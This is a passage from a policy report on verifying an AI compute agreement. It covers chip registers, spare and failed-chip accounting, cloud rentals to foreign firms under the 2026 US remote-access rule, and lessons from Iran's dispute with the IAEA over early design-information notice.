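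If every chip needed its own notice, Party A alone would send more than 20 times as many notices a year as the United States and Russia together sent under New START. A monthly file for an average site would list about 208 replacements, and a clerk could export it from the operator's maintenance records. As with the five-day notices, the operator would update the file when inspectors arrive.

Reporting only the site total has a more serious weakness than delay. A replacement leaves the total unchanged, so 2,500 chips a year could leave an average site without affecting the number that inspectors check. The running count of arrivals and departures at each site would therefore have to include the removed chips:

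installed chips + spares + failed chips in storage + chips away for repair = last declared total + arrivals − approved transfers out − certified destructions.

Here, arrivals exclude chips coming back from repair, because they were never subtracted from the total. Suppose a site starts the year with 50,000 installed chips and 1,000 spares. By the end of March, technicians have replaced 620 chips and sent 400 of the faulty ones to the maker. The site should then have 50,000 installed chips, 380 spares, 220 failed chips on its shelves and 400 at the maker, for the original total of 51,000. If an inspector finds only 180 failed chips on the shelves, 40 are missing, even though every rack is full.

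Negotiators may still want some tolerance for mistakes. With a 0.5% tolerance, the 20 sites together could lose 5,000 chips without explaining them, or 20,000 in a year if the tolerance reset with each quarterly register. Any tolerance should therefore apply to the cumulative difference since the first register.

Nuclear inspectors accept small discrepancies at plants that process powders and liquids, because measurements are never exact, but they expect an exact count of sealed fuel assemblies. Chips can also be counted exactly because they are separate items with serial numbers, so any allowed discrepancy should cover only paperwork delays and should expire when the next file arrives.

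Spares need their own line because they are working chips. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve, or just under 5%. Cui and colleagues project that large systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures, or a quarter of that if servers were available 99.9% of the time instead of 99.5%. Five percent of Party A's stock is 50,000 chips, as many as an average site holds.

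Much of this reserve would be standby servers, which are already in racks and can start work within minutes, so the register should treat them as installed. The operator can keep fewer boxed spares. If a repair takes 60 days, about 8,200 of Party A's chips will be away for repair at any time, so a boxed reserve of around 10,000 would be easy to justify, but one of 50,000 would not. Inspectors could seal the boxes and check the seals, and the operator could record each time it opens one.

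Technicians may also find it quicker to swap a whole server than a single chip. If they did so for every failure, they would remove seven working chips with each faulty one, and 400,000 chips a year would leave Party A's racks. Most would soon return to service, but the register would have to track all of them. The monthly file should therefore list serial numbers rather than count failures.

### Honest errors and signs of diversion

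Clerical mistakes should cause errors in both directions. A technician who forgets to record a removal leaves the register one chip too high, and one who forgets to record an addition leaves it one too low. An average Party A site makes about 5,000 such entries a year. If a random 1% are missing, the site has 50 errors, most of which cancel out. The net difference would typically be about 7 chips, the square root of 50, and would rarely exceed 14.

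A site that is 50 chips short is therefore unlikely to be short by chance. Combining the sites' results makes the test more sensitive. If each of the 20 sites were 14 chips short, no single result would be alarming, but the national shortfall of 280 would be almost nine times the typical random difference of 32.

The calculation assumes that people forget removals and additions equally often, but they may forget removals more often, because new chips come with invoices and nothing similar arrives when old ones leave. Repair records help to distinguish forgotten removals from theft. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies ByteDance's maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 chips. The tickets record the affected chip, the type of fault, the time and often the date the ticket closed. If a chip is missing from the shelves but has a ticket,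 a shipping record and a receipt from the maker, someone probably forgot to update the register.

Tickets can be faked, but many real faults leave traces before the ticket exists. Sun and colleagues trained software to predict failures from readings such as temperature, power and memory errors, and it typically gave between 17 and 36 hours' warning of the failures it caught. It caught 80% of overheating cases but only 42% of failed memory repairs, so a missing warning doesn't show that any one chip's ticket was faked. If a site reported hundreds of overheated chips and almost none had shown a rise in temperature, that would be suspicious. Operators will be reluctant to share continuous readings, which also reveal when chips are busy, but they could hand over the last two days of data for each removed chip.

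Failure rates above those of similar sites are weaker evidence. On Titan, a chip's risk of failure depended on its position and its distance from cool air, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, though some exclusions were precautions. Honest sites can therefore have very different failure rates, and a false list might stand out by spreading failures too evenly across the building.

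This variation could also hide careful cheating. If 4% of Party A's chips failed in a year and it reported 5%, the 10,000 working chips falsely reported as failed would look like ordinary bad luck, yet they would be enough for a forbidden training run within days. Comparing failure rates would not reliably catch this, so inspectors need to see the failed chips.

### Counting broken chips as working

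Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken, defective and surplus chips count as working until the technical body has arranged for their destruction to be certified. Parties may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell the components without permission.

The reason is that someone could repair a broken chip and use it in an unmonitored building. Scher and colleagues also list the repair trade among the black-market channels that governments should watch, and suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to encourage owners to hand them in. The evidence on failures supports their caution, since chips that operators set aside may need only a restart, have slightly less usable memory or run too slowly for a large job, and any of these could still be useful in a secret one. The draft's rule also avoids disputes about whether a chip is really broken.

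The rule allows repair. A chip can go to the maker as a declared transfer and return under the same serial number. If the maker sends a different chip instead, the replacement goes on the register, and the original stays on the maker's list until it is destroyed.

The burden depends mainly on how long certification takes. If it takes 90 days and Party A scraps every chip it replaces, about 12,300 dead chips will be waiting at any time. Under a cap on total compute, these chips would take up 1.2% of Party A's allowance, or 5% if certification took a year. Party A would also need secure storage, and recyclers would lose a supply of usable memory and boards. Inspectors attending a monthly destruction at each site would make 240 visits a year.

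Using one destruction center would save most of that travel. Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose something similar in *Part III* for AI chips with built-in security hardware that can prove how the chips have been used. Operators would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and inspectors would make random visits to check that registered owners still held the rest. Operators would also have to explain any period when a chip was switched off, since someone might have tampered with it then. Before crushing a chip, staff at the center should check the marking on the processor itself, because someone could put a working chip's label on a dead one.

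Nuclear accounting treats losses in more detail. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a measured discard is material that the operator has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of in a way that makes it unsuitable for further nuclear use. An accidental loss is a known quantity of material irretrievably lost in an operational accident. Waste that is unrecoverable for the time being but kept in storage is a separate category. Safeguards on material end when the IAEA determines that it has been used up, diluted or made practically irrecoverable, so the state cannot make that decision alone.

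A chip register could make the same distinctions. Certified destruction would correspond to the measured discard. Broken chips on a shelf would correspond to stored waste and stay in the total. The draft has no separate provision for accidents, and Party A would have no intact chips to present after a fire. If a fire destroyed 400 chips at site 7, Party A could report their serial numbers within 72 hours, keep the debris for inspectors and move the 400 to a separate line until the verification body accepted the loss. If inspectors could identify the remains of only 310, the other 90 would still count as working chips.

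## Reporting who uses chips remotely

A register can list every working, broken and spare chip without recording who uses them. An operator can give a customer the computing capacity of a whole building by opening an account. The customer then sends programs and data and receives results over a network.

Foreign users can get access to computing capacity in several ways. They can rent it by the hour from a cloud provider, at a site shared with many other customers, or reserve a whole cluster for months or years under a long lease. A company can also set up a subsidiary abroad that buys chips there for engineers at the parent's headquarters to use remotely.

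### Sixty thousand chips for 90 days

Suppose a company from Country D rents 60,000 H100-equivalents from a cloud provider in Party A for 90 days, starting on 1 January. This is 6% of Party A's declared stock and more than an average site holds. Much AI training uses 16-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak rate is about 989 trillion operations a second, half its 8-bit rate. If the customer achieves half of that peak, the total over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) is

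60,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^26 operations.

That is about 230 times the largest training run Scher and colleagues would allow, and the customer would pass that limit after nine and a half hours.

The register stays the same because the chips have the same serial numbers, sites and owner on 31 March as on 1 January. An inspector who visited in February would find every chip in its rack, and the electricity use looks like that of any busy data center. When the contract ends, the customer downloads the trained model, which would fit on a few hard drives, and Party A files its next quarterly register without mentioning Country D.

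### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

The best-documented case involves INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. It rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia chips that it could not have bought in China, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The deal covered 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system and was worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. The chips have roughly the capacity of 5,200 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 operations in four or five days at the speed assumed above.

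Alibaba and ByteDance have similarly been accused of training their language models on Nvidia chips in rented data centers in Southeast Asia. In a January 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He also estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-center capacity in a few years, and thought much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That is three times what Party A's sites draw. The Trump administration has accused another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

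Most of this evidence consists of press reports, analysts' estimates and accusations, and none of it gives a reliable total. Company accounts are little help, because a billing address doesn't show where a chip went or who uses it. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan finding that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% in the years after US export controls began. Nvidia stopped disclosing the figure in July 2025.

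Governments in the region are starting to collect more information, but mainly about hardware. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On that description, the government would learn how many chips a site had but not who rented them.

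### Why renting was not an export

Export law has long covered some transfers in which no object crosses a border. Under US "deemed export" rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can require a license. Slides from the semiconductor industry group SEMI (2026) list phone calls, training sessions, computer access and factory tours among the ways such disclosures can happen.

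These rules concern what a person learns. Someone who rents an H100 for a day gets its output but learns almost nothing about how to make one. In January 2009, BIS, which also runs American export controls, issued an opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user.

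In October 2023, BIS required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule was meant to stop companies from getting chips through foreign branches, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). But it did not clearly cover a Chinese company that rented time on someone else's chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that chip demand then fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, where companies built data centers to serve Chinese customers.

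### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced new restrictions on remote access on 15 November 2026, and they took effect four days later. The text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Officials will decide applications case by case.

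The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The 8-bit rate gives the same TPP because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s or five GB200 racks are enough to exceed the threshold. INF Tech's 32 racks would exceed it almost seven times over, and the rental from Party A about 79 times.

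A customer below the 12 million TPP threshold could still perform 10^24 operations, the treaty limit that Scher and colleagues propose. With 757 H100s, one fewer than the rule covers, this would take about a month at half the peak rate.

The rule adds up the capacity a restricted company receives across "linked" data centers, which share work over a network. It also covers customers elsewhere who train models for restricted companies or supply models to them, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

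The rule's most useful idea for a chip register is that a change of user can count as a transfer. If a data center that has served only local customers starts renting more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a transfer within the country and requires a license, even though the chips don't move. The license requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip agreement could define a transfer the same way, so that its notice rules cover large rentals as well as shipments.

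A chip supplier must obtain information about how a foreign data center checks its own clients, including who owns or controls them. If the data center will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

The rule has several gaps. Its text does not cover computing capacity rented from data centers inside the United States. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. A provider that already served a restricted company has 90 days to get a license, so a 90-day rental that began just before the rule took effect could finish without one.

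The legal basis for the interim final rule is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. BIS now contends that the 2023 rule already applied when a restricted company used more than half of a data center's capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. The interim final rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

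### The bill in Congress and checks on cloud customers

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the explicit authority over remote access that critics say it lacks. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item from another location through a network connection, such as a cloud service. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

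In *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that BIS would need seven more employees and about $9 million over 2025–2030 to enforce the bill. It put the cost to companies, including lost foreign business, above $206 million, the level at which Congress counts a mandate on private firms as significant.

The bill has already affected sales, though it is not yet law. Nvidia warned buyers that the bill could expose them to legal action and indicated that it would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

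In an earlier proposal, from January 2024, the Commerce Department sought to require American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed at the end of his first term. The reports on AI training came from the same Biden order as the quarterly reporting rule. Neither that rule nor this proposal was final when Biden left office.

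Part of the idea has returned as a condition on sales. A January 2026 rule on licenses for certain chips going to China requires the buyer to screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The company that holds the chips is therefore responsible for knowing its users, but the rule does not give foreign governments a list of them.

### What a Party could declare

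An AI agreement would need some regular report on remote use. Negotiators could ask for the names of large customers, contracts above a certain size, changes in a site's main user, or totals by customers' home country. The table applies each option to the rental from Party A. The size limits and deadlines are illustrative, and a chip-day is one H100-equivalent rented for one day. If the chips run at half their peak 16-bit rate, 23,400 chip-days are enough for 10^24 operations.

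| Party A reports | Size limit | Deadline | Work the 60,000 chips finish before the report | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers by name | 750 H100-equivalents across all sites | 5 days after the customer passes the limit | 1.3 × 10^25 operations | Who the provider's customers are and how much each rents |
| Large contracts | 23,400 chip-days | 14 days before the start | None | The size, dates and home country of each deal |
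| Changes of main user | More than half of a site | 5 days after the change | 1.3 × 10^25, or no report at all if the customer spreads the work | Which country's company dominates each site |
| Totals by home country | None | 5 days after each month ends | Up to 9.2 × 10^25 | Very little, unless a country has only one large customer |

Reporting customers by name would give the verification body the most information. The body could add up what one company rents from several Parties, even though each Party might see only a modest customer. With a limit of 750 chips, Party A would have at most about 1,300 customers to report at a time, and probably far fewer, because the largest would take tens of thousands of chips each. The drawback is confidentiality, since a provider's customer list is valuable to its competitors and a sudden large rental could reveal that a company is about to train a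 new model.

The verification body could reduce this drawback by keeping the names to itself and giving other Parties only a code for each customer. Each customer would have to have the same code at every provider, because otherwise nobody could add up its rentals.

Contract reports give the earliest warning, but a low limit would produce too many of them. If Party A rented out its whole declared stock all year, it would sell 365 million chip-days, enough for about 15,600 contracts of 23,400 each. A limit of a million chip-days would reduce the maximum to 365 reports a year, but one contract just under it could supply about 43 times the computation that Scher and colleagues would allow. Many cloud customers pay as they go instead of signing for a fixed amount, so the provider would have to keep a running total for each of them and report when it passed the limit.

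Reporting only changes of main user would be the lightest duty, because Party A has 20 sites and each can have only one main user. BIS and Nvidia both use a 50% test of this kind. But a customer that took 3,000 H100-equivalents at every site, or 6% of each, would never appear in a report. Even at a single site of 50,000 H100-equivalents, a customer with just under 25,000 could perform 10^24 operations in about a day without being reported.

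Reporting the total chips rented remotely by customers from each country would reveal the least about any one company, and every Party could file these totals. A customer's home country should be where its ultimate parent is located. Otherwise, a customer could change its reported nationality by signing through a subsidiary. The host government and the customers' home government could both report, as with cross-border shipments. If Party A declared 60,000 H100-equivalents rented to Country D's companies and Country D declared only 10,000, both would have to explain the difference.

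An agreement that capped each country's compute would need these totals anyway, because a cap that counted only chips on a country's territory would miss what its companies rent abroad. If Country D had declared 200,000 H100-equivalents of its own, renting 60,000 more abroad would raise what its companies could use by 30%. The totals don't show whether one company rented all 60,000 or 600 companies rented 100 each, so they are a poor way to enforce a limit on training runs.

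A reasonable system would combine monthly totals from every Party, broken down by customers' home country, with advance notice of the largest contracts. The notice would name the customer only to the verification body. The American rule already has a similar requirement. To use its exemption for recommendation systems, a supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks the supplier made. A provider that can collect this information for an exempt customer can probably collect it for others.

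### Whether outsiders should be allowed to rent

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people outside the coalition rent chips inside it, because the coalition would monitor the chips where they are located. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, regardless of who was renting them. Under the draft, the rental from Party A would be illegal because the training run was too large, and the same run by a company from Party A would also be illegal.

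Renting out computing capacity is easier to reverse than selling chips, because a provider can close an account in minutes, while chips that have gone to a country outside the agreement are hard to recover. Governments that can rent capacity also have less reason to build an unmonitored chip industry of their own.

FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, argues for much stricter rules. It says that a country that blocks chip exports but allows cloud access still lets hostile states train AI models on the chips. BIS adds that restricted companies could use the same capacity to run models for espionage, cyberattacks and weapons development. A limit on training would not prevent most of these uses, because a customer can run an existing model on thousands of rented chips.

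The disagreement depends largely on what an agreement is for. If the Parties want to prevent very large training runs, the customer's nationality matters little as long as monitoring works. If they want to limit the military or economic power that a rival gains from AI, renting chips is almost as useful to the rival as owning them, so the Parties would want to license rentals.

Monitoring would also have to work from the first day, although many of the tools that Scher and Thiergart describe are not ready. Until inspectors can see what a chip is computing, who is renting and how much are among the few clues they have. Training split among sites in several countries would be even harder to detect, because each national inspector might see only a fraction that looks harmless. In the early years, treating large rentals to outsiders as transfers that need consent would be safer, with the rule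 relaxed site by site as monitoring proves reliable.

### Resellers, split contracts and nominal owners

A reseller rents capacity in bulk and sells it on. If a broker in Country C rents the 60,000 H100-equivalents and passes them to the company in Country D, Party A will honestly report a customer from Country C, but its monthly totals will be wrong. The best clue to the resale is the broker's business, since a company with no AI products and few engineers has no obvious use for so many chips.

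Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the provider audit the customer, and warns data-center owners about opaque resellers. A chip agreement could go further and require resellers to name their final users. If a reseller refused, the provider would report the capacity as "user unknown", and the verification body could investigate once the unknown capacity became large. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Singapore's Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. A record of final users would help confirm or refute such allegations.

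If the duty to report depends on a contract's size, customers can easily avoid it by splitting the contract. Eighty companies could each rent 750 H100-equivalents, for a total of 60,000. They would probably leave signs, such as contracts that all start in the same week and end in the same week, or payments from one bank account. Chips that train one model together must also exchange data constantly, so a provider would see heavy traffic between supposedly unrelated customers. A customer could instead rent in short bursts, each below the limit. As with split shipments, the remedy is to add up each customer group's chip-days over the previous 90 days, across all linked sites.

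Nominal owners are harder to find, because the company on the contract may be real and its papers in order. A majority-ownership test is easy to pass. Under the American "Affiliates Rule", restrictions on a blacklisted company automatically cover any firm in which blacklisted companies hold at least 50%, so a firm in which they hold 49% would not be covered. BIS suspended the rule until 10 November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025), and has since issued a notice extending the suspension. The November rule on remote access covers direct and indirect control as well as ownership, partly to catch companies that restructure or spin off a business to avoid it.

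The size of a rental bill can reveal that the customer is a shell company. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 60,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days costs about $260 million. If the customer is six months old, has five employees and reports no revenue, someone else is paying. Party A's government can ask the provider who guaranteed the contract and where the money came from. The guarantor's country is often a better guide to the real user than the address on the account.

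## The IAEA rule on early design information and Iran's withdrawal from it

Notices about transfers, replacements and rentals concern data centers that already exist. A site under construction has no chips to report, but it may hold tens of thousands within weeks of the first delivery. For inspectors to be ready by then, the government has to announce the site in advance.

The closest precedent for early notice of new data centers is an IAEA rule that requires early design information on new nuclear plants. Iran accepted the rule in 2003, stopped applying it in 2007, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. Each change exposed a weakness that negotiators of a chip agreement could avoid.

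### Where the rule sits

Design information is the description of a nuclear facility that a state gives the IAEA so that the agency can plan inspections. Iran's basic duty to provide it comes from its safeguards agreement, a treaty that its parliament ratified and that took effect in 1974. Article 42 makes the information due "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility" but gives no number of days.

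The exact deadline is in a more technical document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which the state and the IAEA settle by exchanging letters. Article 39 of Iran's agreement lets the two sides change these arrangements without amending the agreement itself. *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA*, a legal history by a former US nonproliferation official (Ford 2012), describes one part that applies to the whole country and separate attachments for each plant. The national part is divided into numbered codes. In the IAEA's model text (2017), for example, Code 1.1 covers official communications and Code 9 covers inspections and inspectors. Code 3.1 sets the deadline for design information on new facilities.

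### From 180 days to the day of the decision

The version of Code 3.1 that Iran accepted in 1976 set the deadline for design information at "normally" 180 days before a facility was due to receive nuclear material for the first time. In 1992 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved a stricter version, known as modified Code 3.1. It requires states to submit preliminary design information "as soon as the decision to construct or to authorise construction has been taken", whichever decision comes first, and to update it as their plans change.

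Suppose a government decides in January 2030 to build an enrichment plant and expects it to receive its first uranium in January 2035. Under the 1976 text, the government could wait until July 2034 to report the plant, but the modified text would require it to report in January 2030, four and a half years earlier.

The IAEA had found that 180 days was too short to plan and prepare safeguards (Acton 2009, *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*). The change also followed the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, of a large secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq. The IAEA first made the changes its existing legal authority allowed, including earlier reporting of design information (Hibbs 2015, *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards*). Measures that needed new authority went into the Additional Protocol of 1997.

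A second weakness of the 180-day text was that its deadline depended on the state's own schedule for bringing in uranium. Ford suspects that Iran later hoped to exploit this by building complete plants and leaving them empty. As long as Iran had no plan to bring in uranium within the next 180 days, it could claim that it had nothing to declare. It could then leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and start the plants.

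A rule that set the deadline for declaring a data center by counting back from the first chip delivery would have the same flaw. Party A could finish a building with full power and cooling, truthfully state that it had scheduled no chip deliveries, and leave the site out of its declarations indefinitely.

### Iran accepts the rule and drops it

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran, including an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran formally declared the plant in February 2003 and accepted modified Code 3.1 in a letter to the IAEA on 26 February. Iran was the last state with significant nuclear activities to accept the modified code.

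On 29 March 2007, five days after the UN Security Council adopted another resolution against its nuclear program, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it would return to the 1976 version of the rule. The IAEA's director general replied the next day, and the IAEA has maintained ever since that Iran could not make this change alone. The change had practical effects at three sites.

Iran was building a reactor at Arak whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons, and it refused to send updated design information. In April 2007 it also argued that, because it had returned to the older version of the rule, inspectors' visits were unjustified while construction was at an early stage. It allowed a visit in August 2009 and supplied the updated information in February 2014, under an interim deal with six world powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear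 Program* (2026), a report for the US Congress.

Iran had publicly announced a nuclear power plant at Darkhovin but gave the IAEA no design information until 22 September 2009. Iran called the submission a gesture of goodwill, and a year later the IAEA still described the information as limited.

The third site was an underground enrichment plant near the city of Qom, now usually called Fordow. Iran disclosed it in a letter to the IAEA on 21 September 2009, according to *Has Iran Violated Its Nuclear Safeguards Obligations?* (Sahimi, 2009). Four days later, President Barack Obama spoke about it at a hastily arranged news conference during the G-20 summit in Pittsburgh. A US official quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2009) said the US government had known about the plant "for some time".

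When Iran disclosed Fordow, the plant contained no uranium and none of the centrifuges that would enrich it. Iran was therefore not late under the 1976 text, but it was about two years late under the modified text, even by its own account of when construction had begun.

### Proving when a government decided

Iran claimed that it began building Fordow in 2007, after dropping the modified rule, but satellite images suggest an earlier start. According to Ford, they show construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, a pause, and new activity in 2006, and the IAEA had information suggesting that design work began in 2006. If so, Iran broke the modified rule while it still accepted it.

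The IAEA asked Iran for details of the decision. In November 2015, more than six years after the disclosure, it reported that Iran had still not provided all of them.

Images alone could not settle the question, because a tunnel can serve many purposes. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), Iran treated a site as "general-purpose" until it "allocated" the site to enrichment, and the same pattern was likely at other planned plants. Under that approach, a government can choose afterward what date to give for its decision.

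The excuse would be even easier to make about data centers, because a developer can put up a building long before signing its first AI customer. A chip rule should therefore depend on a dated document that someone outside the government also holds, such as a power contract or a building permit.

Suppose inspectors find a nearly finished 50 MW building in Party A in October. Officials say they decided in September to use it for AI. If notice is due when the government decides, Party A is at most a few weeks late, and nobody can disprove its account. If notice is due when the developer signs a power contract of that size, and the contract dates from March, Party A is seven months late whatever its officials intended. The agreement could also require Parties to keep these records. If a Party could not produce them, the verification body would count the delay from the first visible sign of construction.

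Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require the operator of a nuclear facility to send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to change the facility's purpose, type or capacity, or the kind of material it holds. Final design information would be due at least 200 days before the work starts, and the operator would then have to describe the facility as built. The 200-day deadline backs up the decision date, because an operator could argue about when it made the decision, but the start of the work is much harder to disguise. An operator that has filed nothing by the time work starts is late, whenever it made the decision.

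### The Legal Adviser's opinion

In March 2009, six months before the Qom disclosure, the IAEA's Legal Adviser told the Board how to classify Iran's conduct at Arak and Darkhovin. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) treats the timing of design information separately from inspectors' access.

The Legal Adviser based the analysis of timing on Article 42 of the safeguards agreement and Iran's letter of February 2003. Neither side can amend or suspend the Subsidiary Arrangements without the other's agreement, so Iran could not return to the old text by itself. Its failure to send the information on Arak and Darkhovin was therefore inconsistent with its obligations under those arrangements.

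However, the Legal Adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that following the old version was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement, because Article 42 is broadly worded and the IAEA had accepted the 180-day version as meeting it for about 22 years before 1992. More than 60 states with little nuclear material, and 27 with no safeguards agreement in force, were also not yet bound by a similar rule.

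The Legal Adviser concluded that Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to Arak was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. Code 3.1 governs when a state sends design information and does not affect when inspectors may check it. Article 48 gives the IAEA a continuing right to verify information it has already received, whatever the stage of construction and whether or not nuclear material is present. The refusal also made it harder for the IAEA to ensure that the facility was not being built with a route for diverting material.

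Finally, the Legal Adviser left the consequences to the Board. The word "non-compliance" has no special legal definition in this context and does not oblige the Board to take any particular action. Before deciding, the Board must consider how much assurance existing safeguards provide and give Iran every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

In November 2009, the IAEA Board described Iran's failure to report Fordow as inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements but made no formal finding of non-compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Board has never made such a finding over the design information disputes. If a chip agreement left its notice rule in similar subsidiary arrangements, a Party could miss every deadline and still argue that it had not broken the agreement. The main text should state that a missed notice is a breach, even if the response to a first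 offense is only a warning and an extra visit.

### Do the Subsidiary Arrangements bind?

Iran argued in its defense that its parliament had never ratified the 2003 change. Acton points out that parliament had not ratified the original 1976 arrangements either. Iran had also agreed to several later changes as its plant at Natanz grew, without asking parliament to approve any of them.

Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, made a more careful case for Iran. In *The Qom Enrichment Facility*, Joyner (2010) doubts the IAEA's premise that the Subsidiary Arrangements are a binding treaty. Whether an international document is binding depends on what its parties intended. Iran's safeguards agreement sets out a formal procedure for its own entry into force and for amendments, including approval under Iran's constitution. It sets out no such procedure for the Subsidiary Arrangements, and governments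 often use the word "arrangements" for understandings that are not legally binding.

If Joyner is right, only Article 42 bound Iran. He concludes that Iran complied with it, because no nuclear material had entered Fordow by September 2009. He also concedes that outsiders cannot be sure, since neither the arrangements nor the letters about them are public.

Ford answered that no government had treated Subsidiary Arrangements as optional before 2007. Iran accepted the 1976 version of Code 3.1 as binding, though it had adopted that version in the same way as the 2003 change. His main argument is that the text of the safeguards agreement leaves many essential matters to the arrangements, including the deadline for design information, the records that plants keep and the places inspectors may go. The arrangements can even override the agreement on one matter, the language used for reports. Ford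 concludes that Iran's parliament accepted the arrangements in advance when it ratified a treaty that requires them.

Ford's argument is stronger. The safeguards agreement would be hard to operate if one side could drop the details whenever it liked, and a treaty can validly authorize later decisions that bind its members. Joyner's reading of Article 42 is also weak, because the words "as early as possible" would add nothing if any notice before nuclear material arrives were early enough.

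Even so, Ford calls Iran's conduct a breach of its safeguards obligations without the Legal Adviser's reservation. The IAEA had accepted 180 days' notice for two decades, so it is hard to argue that the treaty alone had always required more.

A chip agreement could avoid the argument by putting the duty and the event that triggers it in the text that parliaments ratify. That text should also make the technical annexes binding on every Party and bar any Party from suspending them alone. All of it should be public, so that outsiders can judge whether a Party is late.

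One advantage of the IAEA's arrangement is that the Board could tighten the deadline without renegotiating every treaty, but each state still had to agree separately. Iran took 11 years, and the Legal Adviser's figures show that dozens of states with little nuclear material had not accepted the updated rules after 17. AI chips change much faster than reactors, so an agreement that needed individual consent for each revision would always leave Parties following different rules. The agreement could let the verification body revise numbers, such as the size of site that requires notice, with effect for all Parties after 90 days. Only the Parties could change the event that triggers notice, through a formal amendment.

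### Who may end it

In June 2010, the Security Council ordered Iran to apply modified Code 3.1, but Iran did not comply. In Ford's view, the order would have created a legal duty even if Iran's other arguments were correct.

Iran began applying the rule again in January 2016, under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The Security Council's earlier demands ended the same month. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and on 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would again stop applying the rule.

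This time, Iran had a different legal argument. The 2015 deal allowed it to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned, and Iran described the measures it was ending as voluntary. The IAEA held that the duty dated from Iran's 2003 letter and did not depend on the deal. But negotiators had also included the duty in the deal, where Iran could claim a right to stop performing it. A temporary deal that repeats a permanent obligation should state that the obligation will outlast the deal.

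In 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it had no plan to build a new nuclear facility in the near future, though Iranian officials had publicly alluded to new plants. When the IAEA later asked for design information, Iran replied that it would provide it "in due time". By its own account, Iran has applied the modified rule for a little over nine of the nearly 24 years since first accepting it.

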